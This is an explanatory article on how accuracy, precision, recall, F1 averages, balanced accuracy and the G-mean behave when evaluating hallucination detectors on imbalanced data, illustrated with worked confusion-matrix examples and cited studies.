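# Metrics for hallucination classifiers when one class is rare: accuracy, precision and recall, G-mean, AUC and the Brier score

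## What a hallucination classifier outputs and how its errors are counted

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they write fluent text that is false or that their source documents do not support. A hallucination classifier, or detector, is a program that estimates whether a piece of a model's output is hallucinated. Developers use these programs to hold back bad answers and to compare models. They usually report a classifier's accuracy, precision and recall, and perhaps its G-mean, AUC or Brier score.

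These metrics measure different things, so when hallucinations are rare in the test data, one can look excellent while another, computed from the same predictions, looks poor. Interpreting them requires knowing what the classifier outputs and how evaluators count its errors.

### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" covers two kinds of error. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination-detection benchmarks, distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with a source such as a document to summarise, from factuality, which is agreement with the facts of the world. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is factual but unfaithful, and one that repeats a mistake in the article is faithful but not factual.

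*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. In early work on machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers applied the word to anything the input document does not support, true or not, and later work extended it to factual errors. The paper gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on open-domain question answering might not.

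Their own definition judges claims against a chosen reference, which may be a document, a database or the world. A response counts as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false by that reference, while a claim that the reference cannot settle counts as unknown. Benchmarks differ in how they treat unsettled claims. RAGTruth, a collection of responses that models wrote from supplied source material, labels "baseless" additions as well as conflicts with the source, so a response with an unsupported claim counts as hallucinated. The size of the hallucinated class therefore depends partly on the definition.

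### From an item to a label

Most classifiers work in the same sequence. An item goes in: a whole response, a single claim, or even a single token, which is the word or word fragment that a language model handles as one unit. The classifier returns a number, the score, and a higher score means that a hallucination is more likely. Somebody has chosen a threshold beforehand. With s for the score and t for the threshold, the rule is

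label = 1 (hallucinated) if s > t, and 0 otherwise.

*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) defines the task this way for models that answer questions about medical images, and it compares methods that compute the score differently. Some methods ask the model the same question ten times and measure how much the answers contradict one another. Others average the negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, so answers with less probable tokens get higher scores. One method trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations.

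The rule that a higher score means a more suspicious answer can fail. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on answers from four small open models, and three of the methods tended to give higher scores to correct answers. One of these, semantic entropy, treats disagreement among repeated answers as a warning sign, but the small models tended to repeat the same misconception when they were wrong and vary their wording when they were right. Cherif reversed the three scores before reporting results. This is reasonable, but it requires the true labels of the test data, which a user with new responses would not have.

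The classifier and the evaluation can also use different units. A detector that scores tokens needs a rule for combining those scores into one verdict on a response, such as taking the highest. Belikova and Rykov count both this rule and the threshold as part of what a published result measures. A verdict on a whole response cannot be converted back into token scores, because it does not show where the error is.

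### The confusion matrix

Take 1,000 responses from a chatbot (the case is invented). Careful reviewers find a hallucination in 50 of them and none in the other 950. A classifier with a fixed threshold flags 135 of the 1,000. Of those 135, 40 really do contain a hallucination and 95 do not. Evaluators arrange the resulting four counts in a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
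| Hallucinated | 40 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 50 |
| Not hallucinated | 95 false positives (FP) | 855 true negatives (TN) | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

"Positive" has the sense it has in medical testing, where a positive result means that the condition is present. The hallucinated responses are the positive class and everything else is the negative class. Four quantities follow from the counts:

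- Prevalence, written π, is the share of items that are hallucinated: (TP + FN) / total = 50 / 1,000 = 0.05.
- Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated items that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 40 / 50 = 0.80. Other names for it are the true positive rate and the recall of the positive class.
- Specificity is the share of the remaining items that it leaves unflagged: TN / (TN + FP) = 855 / 950 = 0.90. This is the recall of the negative class.
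- The false positive rate is one minus specificity: FP / (FP + TN) = 95 / 950 = 0.10.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. A rate of 0.10 means that the classifier wrongly flags a tenth of the 950 sound responses, or 95 responses. Those 95 make up about 70% of its 135 flags, because sound responses far outnumber hallucinated ones.

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) includes a confusion matrix with the same number of cases (1,000), sensitivity (0.80) and specificity (0.90) as the chatbot case, but with 100 positives. The classifier produces 80 true positives and 90 false positives, so nearly half of its flags are correct, compared with fewer than a third in the chatbot case. This difference is due only to prevalence. Baygin and colleagues tested 22 metrics by holding sensitivity and specificity fixed while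 lowering prevalence from 0.10 to 0.01. Eleven of the metrics changed, including accuracy and precision.

A confusion matrix also describes the classifier at only one threshold. Raising the threshold may remove some of the 95 false alarms, but it may turn some of the 40 hits into misses.

### How rare hallucinations are

Language models have no single hallucination rate, because prevalence depends heavily on the unit being labelled. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to find the token at which a hallucinated span begins. They labelled every token as the onset of a hallucinated span, its continuation, or neither. Their test sets contain output from three small open models.

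| Test set and model | Tokens | Onset tokens | All hallucinated tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PsiloQA, SmolLM2 | 10,985 | 265 (2.4%) | 3,188 (29%) |
| PsiloQA, TinyLlama | 32,017 | 707 (2.2%) | 18,995 (59%) |
| RAGTruth, Mistral 7B | 11,914 | 57 (0.48%) | 673 (5.6%) |

In the TinyLlama row, onsets are very rare, but most tokens are hallucinated. On the same text, the positive class would therefore be the minority for a classifier that detects onsets and the majority for one that detects hallucinated tokens.

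Error rates are usually higher per response than per claim, because one false claim is enough to make a response count as wrong. If a response made ten claims and each had an independent 5% chance of being false, about 40% of responses would contain an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives both rates in a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. For the model o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. These increases are far smaller than independent errors would produce, partly because the per-response count leaves out minor errors and probably also because errors cluster in the same responses.

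In RAGTruth, the share of positives depends heavily on whether responses or tokens are classified. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used 2,675 RAGTruth responses and counted 943 of them, or 35%, as hallucinated. In the table above, onset tokens were 0.48% of tokens. The samples differ, since Gupta and Buscaldi took only question-answering output from a single model, but the two shares would be far apart even on identical responses.

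How a dataset was made matters as much. Belikova and Rykov distinguish three kinds of benchmark. Natural benchmarks collect what models write in ordinary use of a task. The makers of semi-natural benchmarks arrange conditions that provoke errors, while the makers of synthetic ones create the errors and can choose how many there are. PsiloQA is semi-natural. Its makers withheld the context that a model needed to answer, which helps explain the 59% for TinyLlama. HaDes, a benchmark of perturbed source text, is synthetic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also uses selected material. It reports factuality on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and warns that these are not representative of traffic. An error rate from such a set is a poor guide to how many hallucinations a deployed classifier would encounter.

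Even with the procedure fixed, the hallucination rate can vary widely with the choice of model or questions. Lawal and colleagues put the same 4,392 questions about endoscopy images to five models, and between 44% and 77% of the answers were hallucinated, depending on the model. Under their strict rule, any answer that an automatic grader scored below 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as a hallucination. Cherif kept the models fixed and varied the questions. The share of hallucinated responses was 2.5% on a set of grade-school science questions, 74% on real search queries, and 93% on questions built around popular misconceptions.

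The share of answers counted as hallucinated also depends on whether refusals are included. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions in a factual test called SimpleQA and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. If an evaluator drops the refusals, which seems natural because they contain no claim to check, the hallucinated shares become 54% and 76%, and the gap between the models shrinks from 49 percentage points to 22. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) drops them. Its classifier judges single answers that a language model has picked from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. In one of its test sets, 55% of all entries were hallucinated, and dropping the refusals raises that share to 72%.

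Hallucination is sometimes the majority class. In the part of the benchmark by Liu, Xue and colleagues that concerns broken instructions, 1,600 of 2,294 responses are hallucinated, so sound responses are the rare class. Readers need to know which class is rare and which one the evaluators call positive before they can interpret a published score. Sawczyn and colleagues state that they code hallucinated as 1 and factual as 0, but another team could make "factual" the positive class. In the chatbot case, that swap would change the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.90 and the prevalence from 0.05 to 0.95, even though the predictions would be the same.

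### Labels, rankings and probabilities

The confusion matrix compares the classifier's predicted labels with the true ones. An evaluator can use it to compute accuracy, precision, recall and the G-mean, which is the square root of sensitivity times specificity. None of these metrics depends on how far a score was above or below the threshold.

Scores carry more information than labels because they put the items in order. The AUC depends only on that order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. The scores can therefore be on any scale and need not be probabilities. For example, an average negative log-probability has no upper limit but can still rank responses.

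When a classifier's scores are probabilities, about 30% of the items that receive 0.3 should turn out to be hallucinated. The Brier score needs probabilities because it is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 for hallucinated and 0 for not. Some classifiers produce probabilities by design. KG-Guard passes its raw score s through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The decision models that Liu, Xue and colleagues tested choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each, and the evaluators label a response as hallucinated when the probability of the "hallucinated" verdict exceeds 0.5.

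A number between 0 and 1 may be a poor probability estimate, or not a probability at all. Liu, Xue and colleagues found the decision models overconfident. Cherif's self-consistency score, one minus the average agreement among five repeated answers, also runs from 0 to 1. In the eighth of responses with the highest scores, the average score was about 0.43 and 73% of the responses were hallucinated. In the lowest eighth, the average was about 0.07 and 36% were hallucinated. The score gives some information about which responses to distrust, but reading 0.07 as a 7% risk would badly understate the risk, and a threshold of 0.5, which seems neutral, would miss most of the hallucinations.

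Suppose someone halves every score in the chatbot example and halves the threshold too. The classifier still flags the same 135 responses, so the confusion matrix doesn't change. The order of the responses doesn't change either, so the AUC stays the same. But a response that scored 0.8 now scores 0.4, and if the old scores were accurate probabilities, the new ones are half what they should be. It is always possible to turn probabilities into a ranking and a ranking into labels, but not to go back, because a list of labels no longer contains the order.

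*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011), a theoretical paper on how performance metrics relate to one another, cites an earlier classification that sorted more than a dozen metrics into three families according to how they correlated. For a hallucination classifier, accuracy, precision, recall and the G-mean measure whether the labels are right at one threshold. The AUC measures whether the ranking is right, and the Brier score and similar metrics measure whether the probabilities are right.

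## Accuracy, and precision and recall for each class

Accuracy is the share of all items that a classifier labels correctly, or (TP + TN) / total. In the chatbot case it is (40 + 855) / 1,000 = 89.5%. A program that never flagged anything would be right about the 950 sound responses and wrong about the 50 hallucinated ones, so its accuracy would be 95%. It would score higher than the classifier even though it finds no hallucinations and the classifier finds 80% of them.

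### Why accuracy can favour doing nothing

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, with prevalence as the weight:

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity = 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.895.

At 5% prevalence, accuracy weights specificity nineteen times as heavily as sensitivity. If the classifier found all 50 hallucinations and still raised 95 false alarms, its accuracy would rise by one percentage point, to 90.5%. Removing 10 of the false alarms instead would raise accuracy by the same amount.

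Compared with never flagging, each true positive corrects an error and each false positive adds one. A classifier is therefore more accurate than never flagging only if it produces more true positives than false positives, that is, if more than half of its flags are correct. The chatbot classifier produces 40 true positives and 95 false positives, so it is less accurate. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be more accurate than never flagging if prevalence were above one in nine, or about 11%.

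When hallucinations are the majority, a program that flags everything sets the baseline for accuracy. The baseline is therefore the larger of π and 1 − π, and it varies a great deal between test sets. In Cherif's experiments it would be 97.5% on the grade-school science questions and 93% on the questions about popular misconceptions. An accuracy of 92% would be below the baseline on both, but it would be an excellent result on a balanced set.

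The problem also affects comparisons between classifiers. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two automated judges that look for safety violations in 1,000 model responses, 83 of which contain one.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Never flagging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations found (of 83) | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| False alarms (of 917) | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |

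Accuracy ranks the three judges in the reverse order of how many violations they find. Collot and colleagues use this case to argue for balanced accuracy, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, which is highest for Judge A.

Accuracy is still the right measure in some settings. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) describes it as an estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct, tied to the class shares of one dataset. A developer needs that probability if both kinds of error are equally bad and hallucinations are as common in the test set as in the responses the classifier will meet in use. Under those conditions, the 95% baseline, which flags nothing, is the better choice because it makes 50 errors and the chatbot classifier makes 105. Few developers are in that position. The classifier catches 40 hallucinations and raises 95 false alarms,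 so it is worth running if a missed hallucination is more than about 2.4 times (95 / 40) as bad as a false alarm.

Some tests also have balanced classes by design. If a judge has to pick the better of two responses, each pair contains one better and one worse response, and Collot and colleagues consider accuracy suitable for such tests.

### Four figures in place of one

Precision and recall can be computed for each class. The two recalls are the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Precision for a class is the share of items labeled as that class that actually belong to it.

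| Class | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated | 40 / 135 = 29.6% | 40 / 50 = 80.0% |
| Not hallucinated | 855 / 865 = 98.8% | 855 / 950 = 90.0% |

About seven in ten of the flagged responses are sound, and about one in 87 of the unflagged responses contains a hallucination. Reporting only the lower row would make the classifier look nearly perfect.

The 98.8% precision for the "not hallucinated" label is much less impressive than it looks, because 95% of the responses are sound. A classifier that never flagged anything would have a precision of 95% for this label, and one that flagged 135 responses at random would average the same. Even a classifier that caught none of the 50 hallucinations and raised 95 false alarms would reach 855 / 905, or 94.5%. Nearly every possible classifier falls between 94.5% and 100%, and the range would be narrower if only 1% of the responses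 were hallucinated.

Hallucinations make up 5% of all responses and 1.2% of the unflagged ones, so the classifier cuts the risk by a little over three quarters for a reader who sees only unflagged responses. This reduction is hard to see when comparing the shares of responses without hallucinations, 95% and 98.8%.

### How precision depends on prevalence

With TPR for the true positive rate (sensitivity) and FPR for the false positive rate, correct flags make up π × TPR of all items and wrong flags make up (1 − π) × FPR, which gives

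precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The next table applies this formula to the chatbot classifier, with TPR fixed at 0.80 and FPR at 0.10, and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Precision, hallucinated | Precision, not hallucinated | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 88.9% | 81.8% | 85.0% | 50% |
| 5% | 29.6% | 98.8% | 89.5% | 95% |
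| 1% | 7.5% | 99.8% | 89.9% | 99% |

When prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, the share of the classifier's flags that are correct drops from eight in nine to less than one in ten. This happens even though the classifier is unchanged and its accuracy rises slightly.

Writing the same relation in odds makes it easier to use. The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that a random item is hallucinated, multiplied by TPR / FPR:

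precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

For the chatbot classifier, TPR / FPR is 8. At 5% prevalence the starting odds are 1 to 19, so the odds that a flag is correct are 8 to 19, meaning 8 of every 27 flags are correct. At the same sensitivity, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 4.2% (a ratio of 19) for half of its flags to be correct, and below 0.5% for 90% to be correct.

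When hallucinations are rare, reducing false alarms usually raises precision more than catching more hallucinations does. Raising the chatbot classifier's sensitivity from 80% to 100% would increase its precision from 29.6% to only 34.5%. Halving its false positive rate instead would increase precision to 45.7%.

The odds form also lets readers convert a published precision to a different prevalence without knowing the recall. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark for hallucinations in AI-written code, pairs each of 1,951 correct completions with a hallucinated one, so prevalence is 50%. Precision for the top six of its eight judge models ranges from 93.4% to 98.6%. If the judges' error rates stayed the same at 5% prevalence, those two figures would fall to about 43% and 79%, and the gap between them would grow from about 5 points to 36.

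Prevalence can also change which errors seem most urgent. *Delulu* concludes that recall is the bottleneck for every judge, and that detection will improve mainly by catching missed hallucinations. A judge with 80% recall and 93.4% precision, both within the benchmark's reported ranges, would miss 390 hallucinations and wrongly flag 110 correct completions over the 1,951 pairs. Over the chatbot's 1,000 responses, a judge with the same recall and false-positive rate would miss 10 hallucinations and wrongly flag about 54 correct responses.

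These conversions assume that TPR and FPR stay the same on the new data. Opitz points out that we can use recall to estimate precision on a dataset with different class shares, but can't use old precision figures to estimate new recall. This is a good reason to publish recall for both classes. But he calls the estimate idealised because it accounts for changes in how common each class is, but not for changes in what the items are like. If the hallucinations in the test set are crude and those in real use are subtle, recall on hallucinations will fall, and precision will be lower than the formula predicts.

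### A detector with 85% precision

A recent detector shows how much high precision can depend on the test set. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) score answers using a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally while processing text. They use fifty example questions to calculate the average difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers. They then score a new answer by how far its hidden state lies in that direction. High scores indicate correct answers, so the detector flags answers that score below the threshold.

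They tested the detector on 500 multiple-choice science questions, treating every answer option as a separate item. This gave 500 correct answers and 1,499 wrong ones. With the threshold at zero, the detector flags 56.9% of the wrong answers and 29.7% of the correct ones, and its precision is 85.2%:

0.75 × 0.569 / (0.75 × 0.569 + 0.25 × 0.297) ≈ 0.852.

Three quarters of the answers were wrong, so flagging every answer would give 75% precision and 75% accuracy. The detector's precision is ten points higher, but its accuracy at this threshold is only about 60%.

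At 5% prevalence, the same rates would give a precision of only about 9%. Among 1,000 answers, the detector would flag about 28 of the 50 wrong ones and 282 of the 950 correct ones. The other published thresholds give similar results.

| Wrong answers flagged (TPR) | Correct answers flagged (FPR) | Precision in the test (75% wrong) | Precision at 5% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30.7% | 10.5% | 89.7% | 13.3% |
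| 40.4% | 17.1% | 87.6% | 11.1% |
| 56.9% | 29.7% | 85.2% | 9.2% |
| 64.5% | 40.0% | 82.8% | 7.8% |
| 72.0% | 50.1% | 81.1% | 7.0% |

The rates are approximate. Armstrong and colleagues calculated them from bell curves fitted to the scores instead of counting flags. Only the rates in the second and third rows match the means and standard deviations they report. In every row, though, the test precision follows from the two rates beside it.

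Armstrong and colleagues say that precision is high because wrong answers outnumber correct ones three to one, and that the method is not reliable as a stand-alone detector. A reader who saw only the 85.2% would not know this. Even the 9% may be optimistic for a chatbot, since the wrong answers in the test were exam options, not text written by a model. When the team used the same scores to choose among a model's own free-form answers to trivia questions, the share of correct answers fell from 36.0% to 35.3%.

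### F1

Many papers on hallucination detection combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score. It is their harmonic mean, which also has a simple form in counts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

For the hallucinated class in the chatbot case, F1 is 80 / (80 + 95 + 10) = 43.2%. The ordinary average of the precision (29.6%) and recall (80%) is 54.8%. F1 is lower because it is a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of its two inputs, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 from recall alone.

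The F1 formula does not include true negatives. Suppose the developers add 9,000 greetings and other harmless replies to the test set, and the classifier correctly leaves them all unflagged. Accuracy rises from 89.5% to 98.95%, while F1 stays at 43.2%. This is a good property if the extra items are of no interest. *F* (2020), a paper on a transformed version of the F-measure, gives the examples of search engines, where nobody cares how many irrelevant documents stayed hidden, and fraud detection, where legitimate transactions may be very numerous. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015), which mostly lists the metric's flaws, also accepts this property as reasonable for someone interested in only one class.

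F1 is therefore known as the metric for imbalanced data. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination research, recommends it for such datasets as a balanced and accurate measure. The recommendation is only partly right. Easy negatives cannot inflate the F1 of the hallucinated class as they inflate accuracy, but F1 still depends on prevalence because it includes precision. If the classifier had wrongly flagged a tenth of the 9,000 extra responses, as it did with the original sound ones, its F1 would have dropped to 7.4%.

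F1 also depends on which class the evaluators call positive. For the "not hallucinated" class, the same 1,000 predictions give an F1 of 1,710 / 1,815, or 94.2%. By default, the *f1_score* function in scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, reports F1 only for the class coded 1. A team that codes "not hallucinated" as 1 would therefore get 0.94, while a team that codes "hallucinated" as 1 would get 0.43. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by stating that hallucinated instances are the positive class and by reporting precision and recall with F1.

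Like accuracy, F1 needs a baseline. A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π).

| Prevalence | F1 of the chatbot classifier | F1 of flagging everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 84.2% | 66.7% |
| 5% | 43.2% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 13.7% | 2.0% |

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by flagging every item. If there are a hallucinated items and the classifier flags c items at random, the expected number of true positives is π × c, and the expected F1 is 2πc / (a + c). This rises with c, so it is highest when every item is flagged. In the chatbot case, flagging 135 responses at random would give an expected F1 of 7.3%, against 9.5% for flagging all 1,000.

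When the positive class is common, the baseline of flagging every answer can be hard to beat. In the test by Armstrong and colleagues, this baseline would have an F1 of 85.7%, while their detector's F1 with the threshold at zero works out to 68.2%.

The baseline can also change how we interpret a comparison between datasets. Gupta and Buscaldi report F1 separately for onset and continuation tokens, and leave out the majority class of sound tokens so that it doesn't inflate the results. The next table compares their simplest classifier's F1 on continuation tokens with the F1 from labelling every token a continuation.

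| Model that wrote the text | Share of continuation tokens | F1 | F1 of labelling every token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyLlama | 57% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| SmolLM2 | 27% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The highest F1, 0.80 for TinyLlama, is only 0.07 above its baseline, while the lowest, 0.46, is 0.36 above. The published precision and recall imply that the classifier mislabelled about 49% of the other tokens in TinyLlama's text and only about 2.4% of them in Mistral's. Gupta and Buscaldi say that the large share of continuation tokens inflates their F1 scores. The scores therefore don't show that detection worked nearly twice as well on TinyLlama.

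### Macro, micro and weighted averages

Papers often report a single precision, recall or F1 for both classes, averaged in one of several ways. A macro average is the unweighted mean of the two class values. A weighted average multiplies each value by its class's share of the items and adds the results. A micro average applies the formula to the pooled counts of both classes.

With two classes, micro F1 equals accuracy. Every error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other, so the pooled counts in the chatbot case are 895 true positives, 105 false positives and 105 false negatives. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 89.5%. Opitz proves the same equality for any number of classes, if each item has exactly one true label and exactly one predicted label.

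| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of never flagging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated class | 29.6% | 80.0% | 43.2% | 0% |
| Not hallucinated class | 98.8% | 90.0% | 94.2% | 97.4% |
| Macro average | 64.2% | 85.0% | 68.7% | 48.7% |
| Micro average | 89.5% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.0% |
| Weighted average | 95.4% | 89.5% | 91.7% | 92.6% |

All the figures for the chatbot classifier come from the same four counts, yet a paper could truthfully report an "F1" anywhere from 43% to 94%.

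The weighted average is the most misleading of the three when hallucinations are rare. At 5% prevalence, the hallucinated class has a weight of only one twentieth, so the classifier's weak precision on that class barely affects the average. Weighted F1, like accuracy, is lower for this classifier than for one that never flags a response. A very cautious classifier that flags 5 responses, all correctly, and misses the other 45 hallucinations has a recall of 10% and an F1 of 18.2% on the hallucinated class. Yet its weighted F1 is 93.7%, higher than that of the classifier that found 40.

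Some authors nevertheless choose the weighted average because their classes differ in size. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* does so when sorting hallucinations into three types, and also reports F1 for each type, so readers can see whether the average is high mainly because of a common type. Opitz finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy, and adds that an extra error can sometimes raise weighted F1.

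Macro F1 is better suited to rare classes, because the hallucinated class's F1 counts for half of the average however rare the class is. In the chatbot case, the classifier's macro F1 is twenty points higher than it would be if it never flagged anything. But labelling everything "not hallucinated" already gives that class an F1 of 97.4%, while flagging everything gives the hallucinated class only 9.5%. Most of the variation in macro F1 therefore comes from the rare class, and Lipton and colleagues argue for this reason that macro F1 effectively gives rare labels more than equal weight. Macro F1 also changes with prevalence, because both classes' F1 scores do.

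Macro F1 also has two formulas. The common one averages the class F1 scores, which gives 68.7% in the chatbot case. The other takes the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall, which gives 73.2%. Opitz cites a proof that the two can differ by as much as 50 percentage points, and mentions a team in a research competition that learned too late that the organisers were using the other version. Of the 42 overview papers he examined for classification competitions in language processing, only 23.8% printed a formula for their metric.

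A reader can sometimes tell that a published F1 is not the score of a single class. The F1 of one class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, so it cannot be lower than both. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 87.51%, a recall of 81.56% and an F1 of 75.39% for its detector on RAGTruth. The harmonic mean of that precision and recall is 84.4%. The three other methods in the same table show the same pattern.

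Averaging is one possible explanation. According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *precision_recall_fscore_support*, a weighted F-score may not lie between precision and recall. The cautious classifier above is an example, with a weighted precision of 95.7%, a weighted recall of 95.5% and a weighted F1 of 93.7%. However, Jia and colleagues define F1 only as the harmonic mean of precision and recall and name no averaging rule, so it is unclear how they got 75.39% or how well their detector does on hallucinated answers alone.

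### When a classifier flags little or nothing

A classifier that rarely flags anything can have perfect precision. In one of Gupta and Buscaldi's experiments, a detector of onset tokens in Mistral's output has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.02. The test set contains 57 such tokens, so the detector flagged only one token, correctly. A single false alarm would have halved its precision. Its F1 of 0.03 better reflects its usefulness.

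If a classifier flags nothing, its precision for the hallucinated class is undefined, because TP / (TP + FP) is 0 / 0. By default, scikit-learn returns 0 with a warning, but users can have it return 1 or leave the undefined value out of any average. For a program that never flags anything in the chatbot case, macro precision would be 47.5% with the value set to 0, 97.5% with it set to 1, and 95% with it left out. A reported precision of 0 may therefore mean that every flag was wrong or that there were no flags. Recall is 0 in both cases, so only the number of flags distinguishes them.

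F1 is more robust here. When calculated from counts, it gives a classifier that flags nothing 0 / (0 + 0 + 50) = 0, with no need for a special rule. The formula is undefined only if the test set contains no hallucinations and the classifier raises no flags, which is a perfect result. Scikit-learn also returns 0 by default in that case. If evaluators compute F1 separately for each document and then average the scores, with that default every sound document that the classifier correctly left alone lowers the average.

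## G-mean and balanced accuracy

Unlike accuracy, precision and F1, balanced accuracy and the G-mean do not change with prevalence if a classifier's error rates stay the same, because they use only its sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and the G-mean is the square root of their product. For the chatbot classifier,

balanced accuracy = (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 85.0%,

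G-mean = √(0.80 × 0.90) = √0.72 ≈ 84.9%.

The two figures are close because this classifier does about equally well on both classes. They can differ widely when a classifier does much worse on one class than on the other.

### Oil spills in radar images

The G-mean came into machine learning through a project to find oil spills in satellite radar images. In *Learning When Negative Examples Abound* (1997), Kubat, Holte and Matwin used two datasets with about 17 other examples for every oil slick (350 to 21 and 400 to 24). They chose the G-mean because it matched their customer's requirements, and they expected most of their ideas to hold for other criteria.

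For each measured attribute, their learning program, SHRINK, looks for a range of values that contains many slicks and few other examples. It starts with the narrowest range that contains every slick in the training data, trims one end at a time, and keeps the range with the highest G-mean. On the first oil dataset, SHRINK reached a G-mean of 67.5%, against 48.2% for a standard decision-tree program. On the second dataset, the decision tree did better, with 80.5% against SHRINK's 73.8%. When the team made SHRINK maximise accuracy instead, it labelled everything negative whenever negatives outnumbered positives by more than three to one.

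The same three researchers published a longer paper on the project in 1998. Its data contained 41 slicks and 896 lookalikes, according to *imbalanced classification model to detect oil spills*, a Machine Learning Mastery tutorial that uses the same data. A program that labeled everything a lookalike would have an accuracy of almost 96% and a G-mean of zero.

### How the two averages differ

If d is the difference between the two recalls, then

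G-mean² = balanced accuracy² − (d / 2)².

The G-mean is therefore never above balanced accuracy, and equals it only when the two recalls are equal. The gap between the two metrics grows slowly at first as the recalls move apart. With a balanced accuracy of 85%, the G-mean is less than 0.2 points lower when the recalls are 10 points apart, and 1.3 points lower when they are 30 points apart. The gap is much larger when a classifier finds hardly any of one class, as the second row of this table shows. All the rows refer to the 1,000 chatbot responses, and the figures for random flags are expected values.

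| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | G-mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot classifier | 80% | 90% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| 5 flags, all correct | 10% | 100% | 55.0% | 31.6% |
| 135 flags at random | 13.5% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 34.2% |
| 500 flags at random | 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| No flags | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 1,000 flags | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |

Balanced accuracy is 50% for every classifier that has no information, however many responses it flags. A classifier that flags at random can have a G-mean anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how many responses it flags. In the table, 135 random flags therefore have a higher G-mean than five correct ones, although few developers would prefer the random flags, 95% of which would be wrong.

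Neither metric depends on which class the evaluators call positive, since swapping the classes only swaps the two recalls. Both are also unaffected by prevalence as long as the recalls stay fixed. But adding easy negatives can raise specificity, which inflates the G-mean, though less than it inflates accuracy. For example, adding the 9,000 harmless replies that left the chatbot classifier's F1 unchanged would raise its specificity to 99.0% and its G-mean from 84.9% to 89.0%.

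The condition also fails if the developers retrain the classifier on data with a different prevalence. Kubat and colleagues showed this with artificial data, keeping 50 positive training examples and increasing the negatives from 50 to 800. The decision tree's G-mean fell from about 70% to below 40%, because the tree increasingly labelled the region where the classes overlapped as negative. The lower G-mean correctly reflected that the tree had become worse at finding positives.

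Balanced accuracy has a further use when the aim is to compare how often different models hallucinate. It equals (1 + J) / 2, where J is a statistic called Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Collot and colleagues recommend J, and therefore balanced accuracy, for choosing the judge in such comparisons. A short formula explains why:

share of responses flagged = FPR + J × π.

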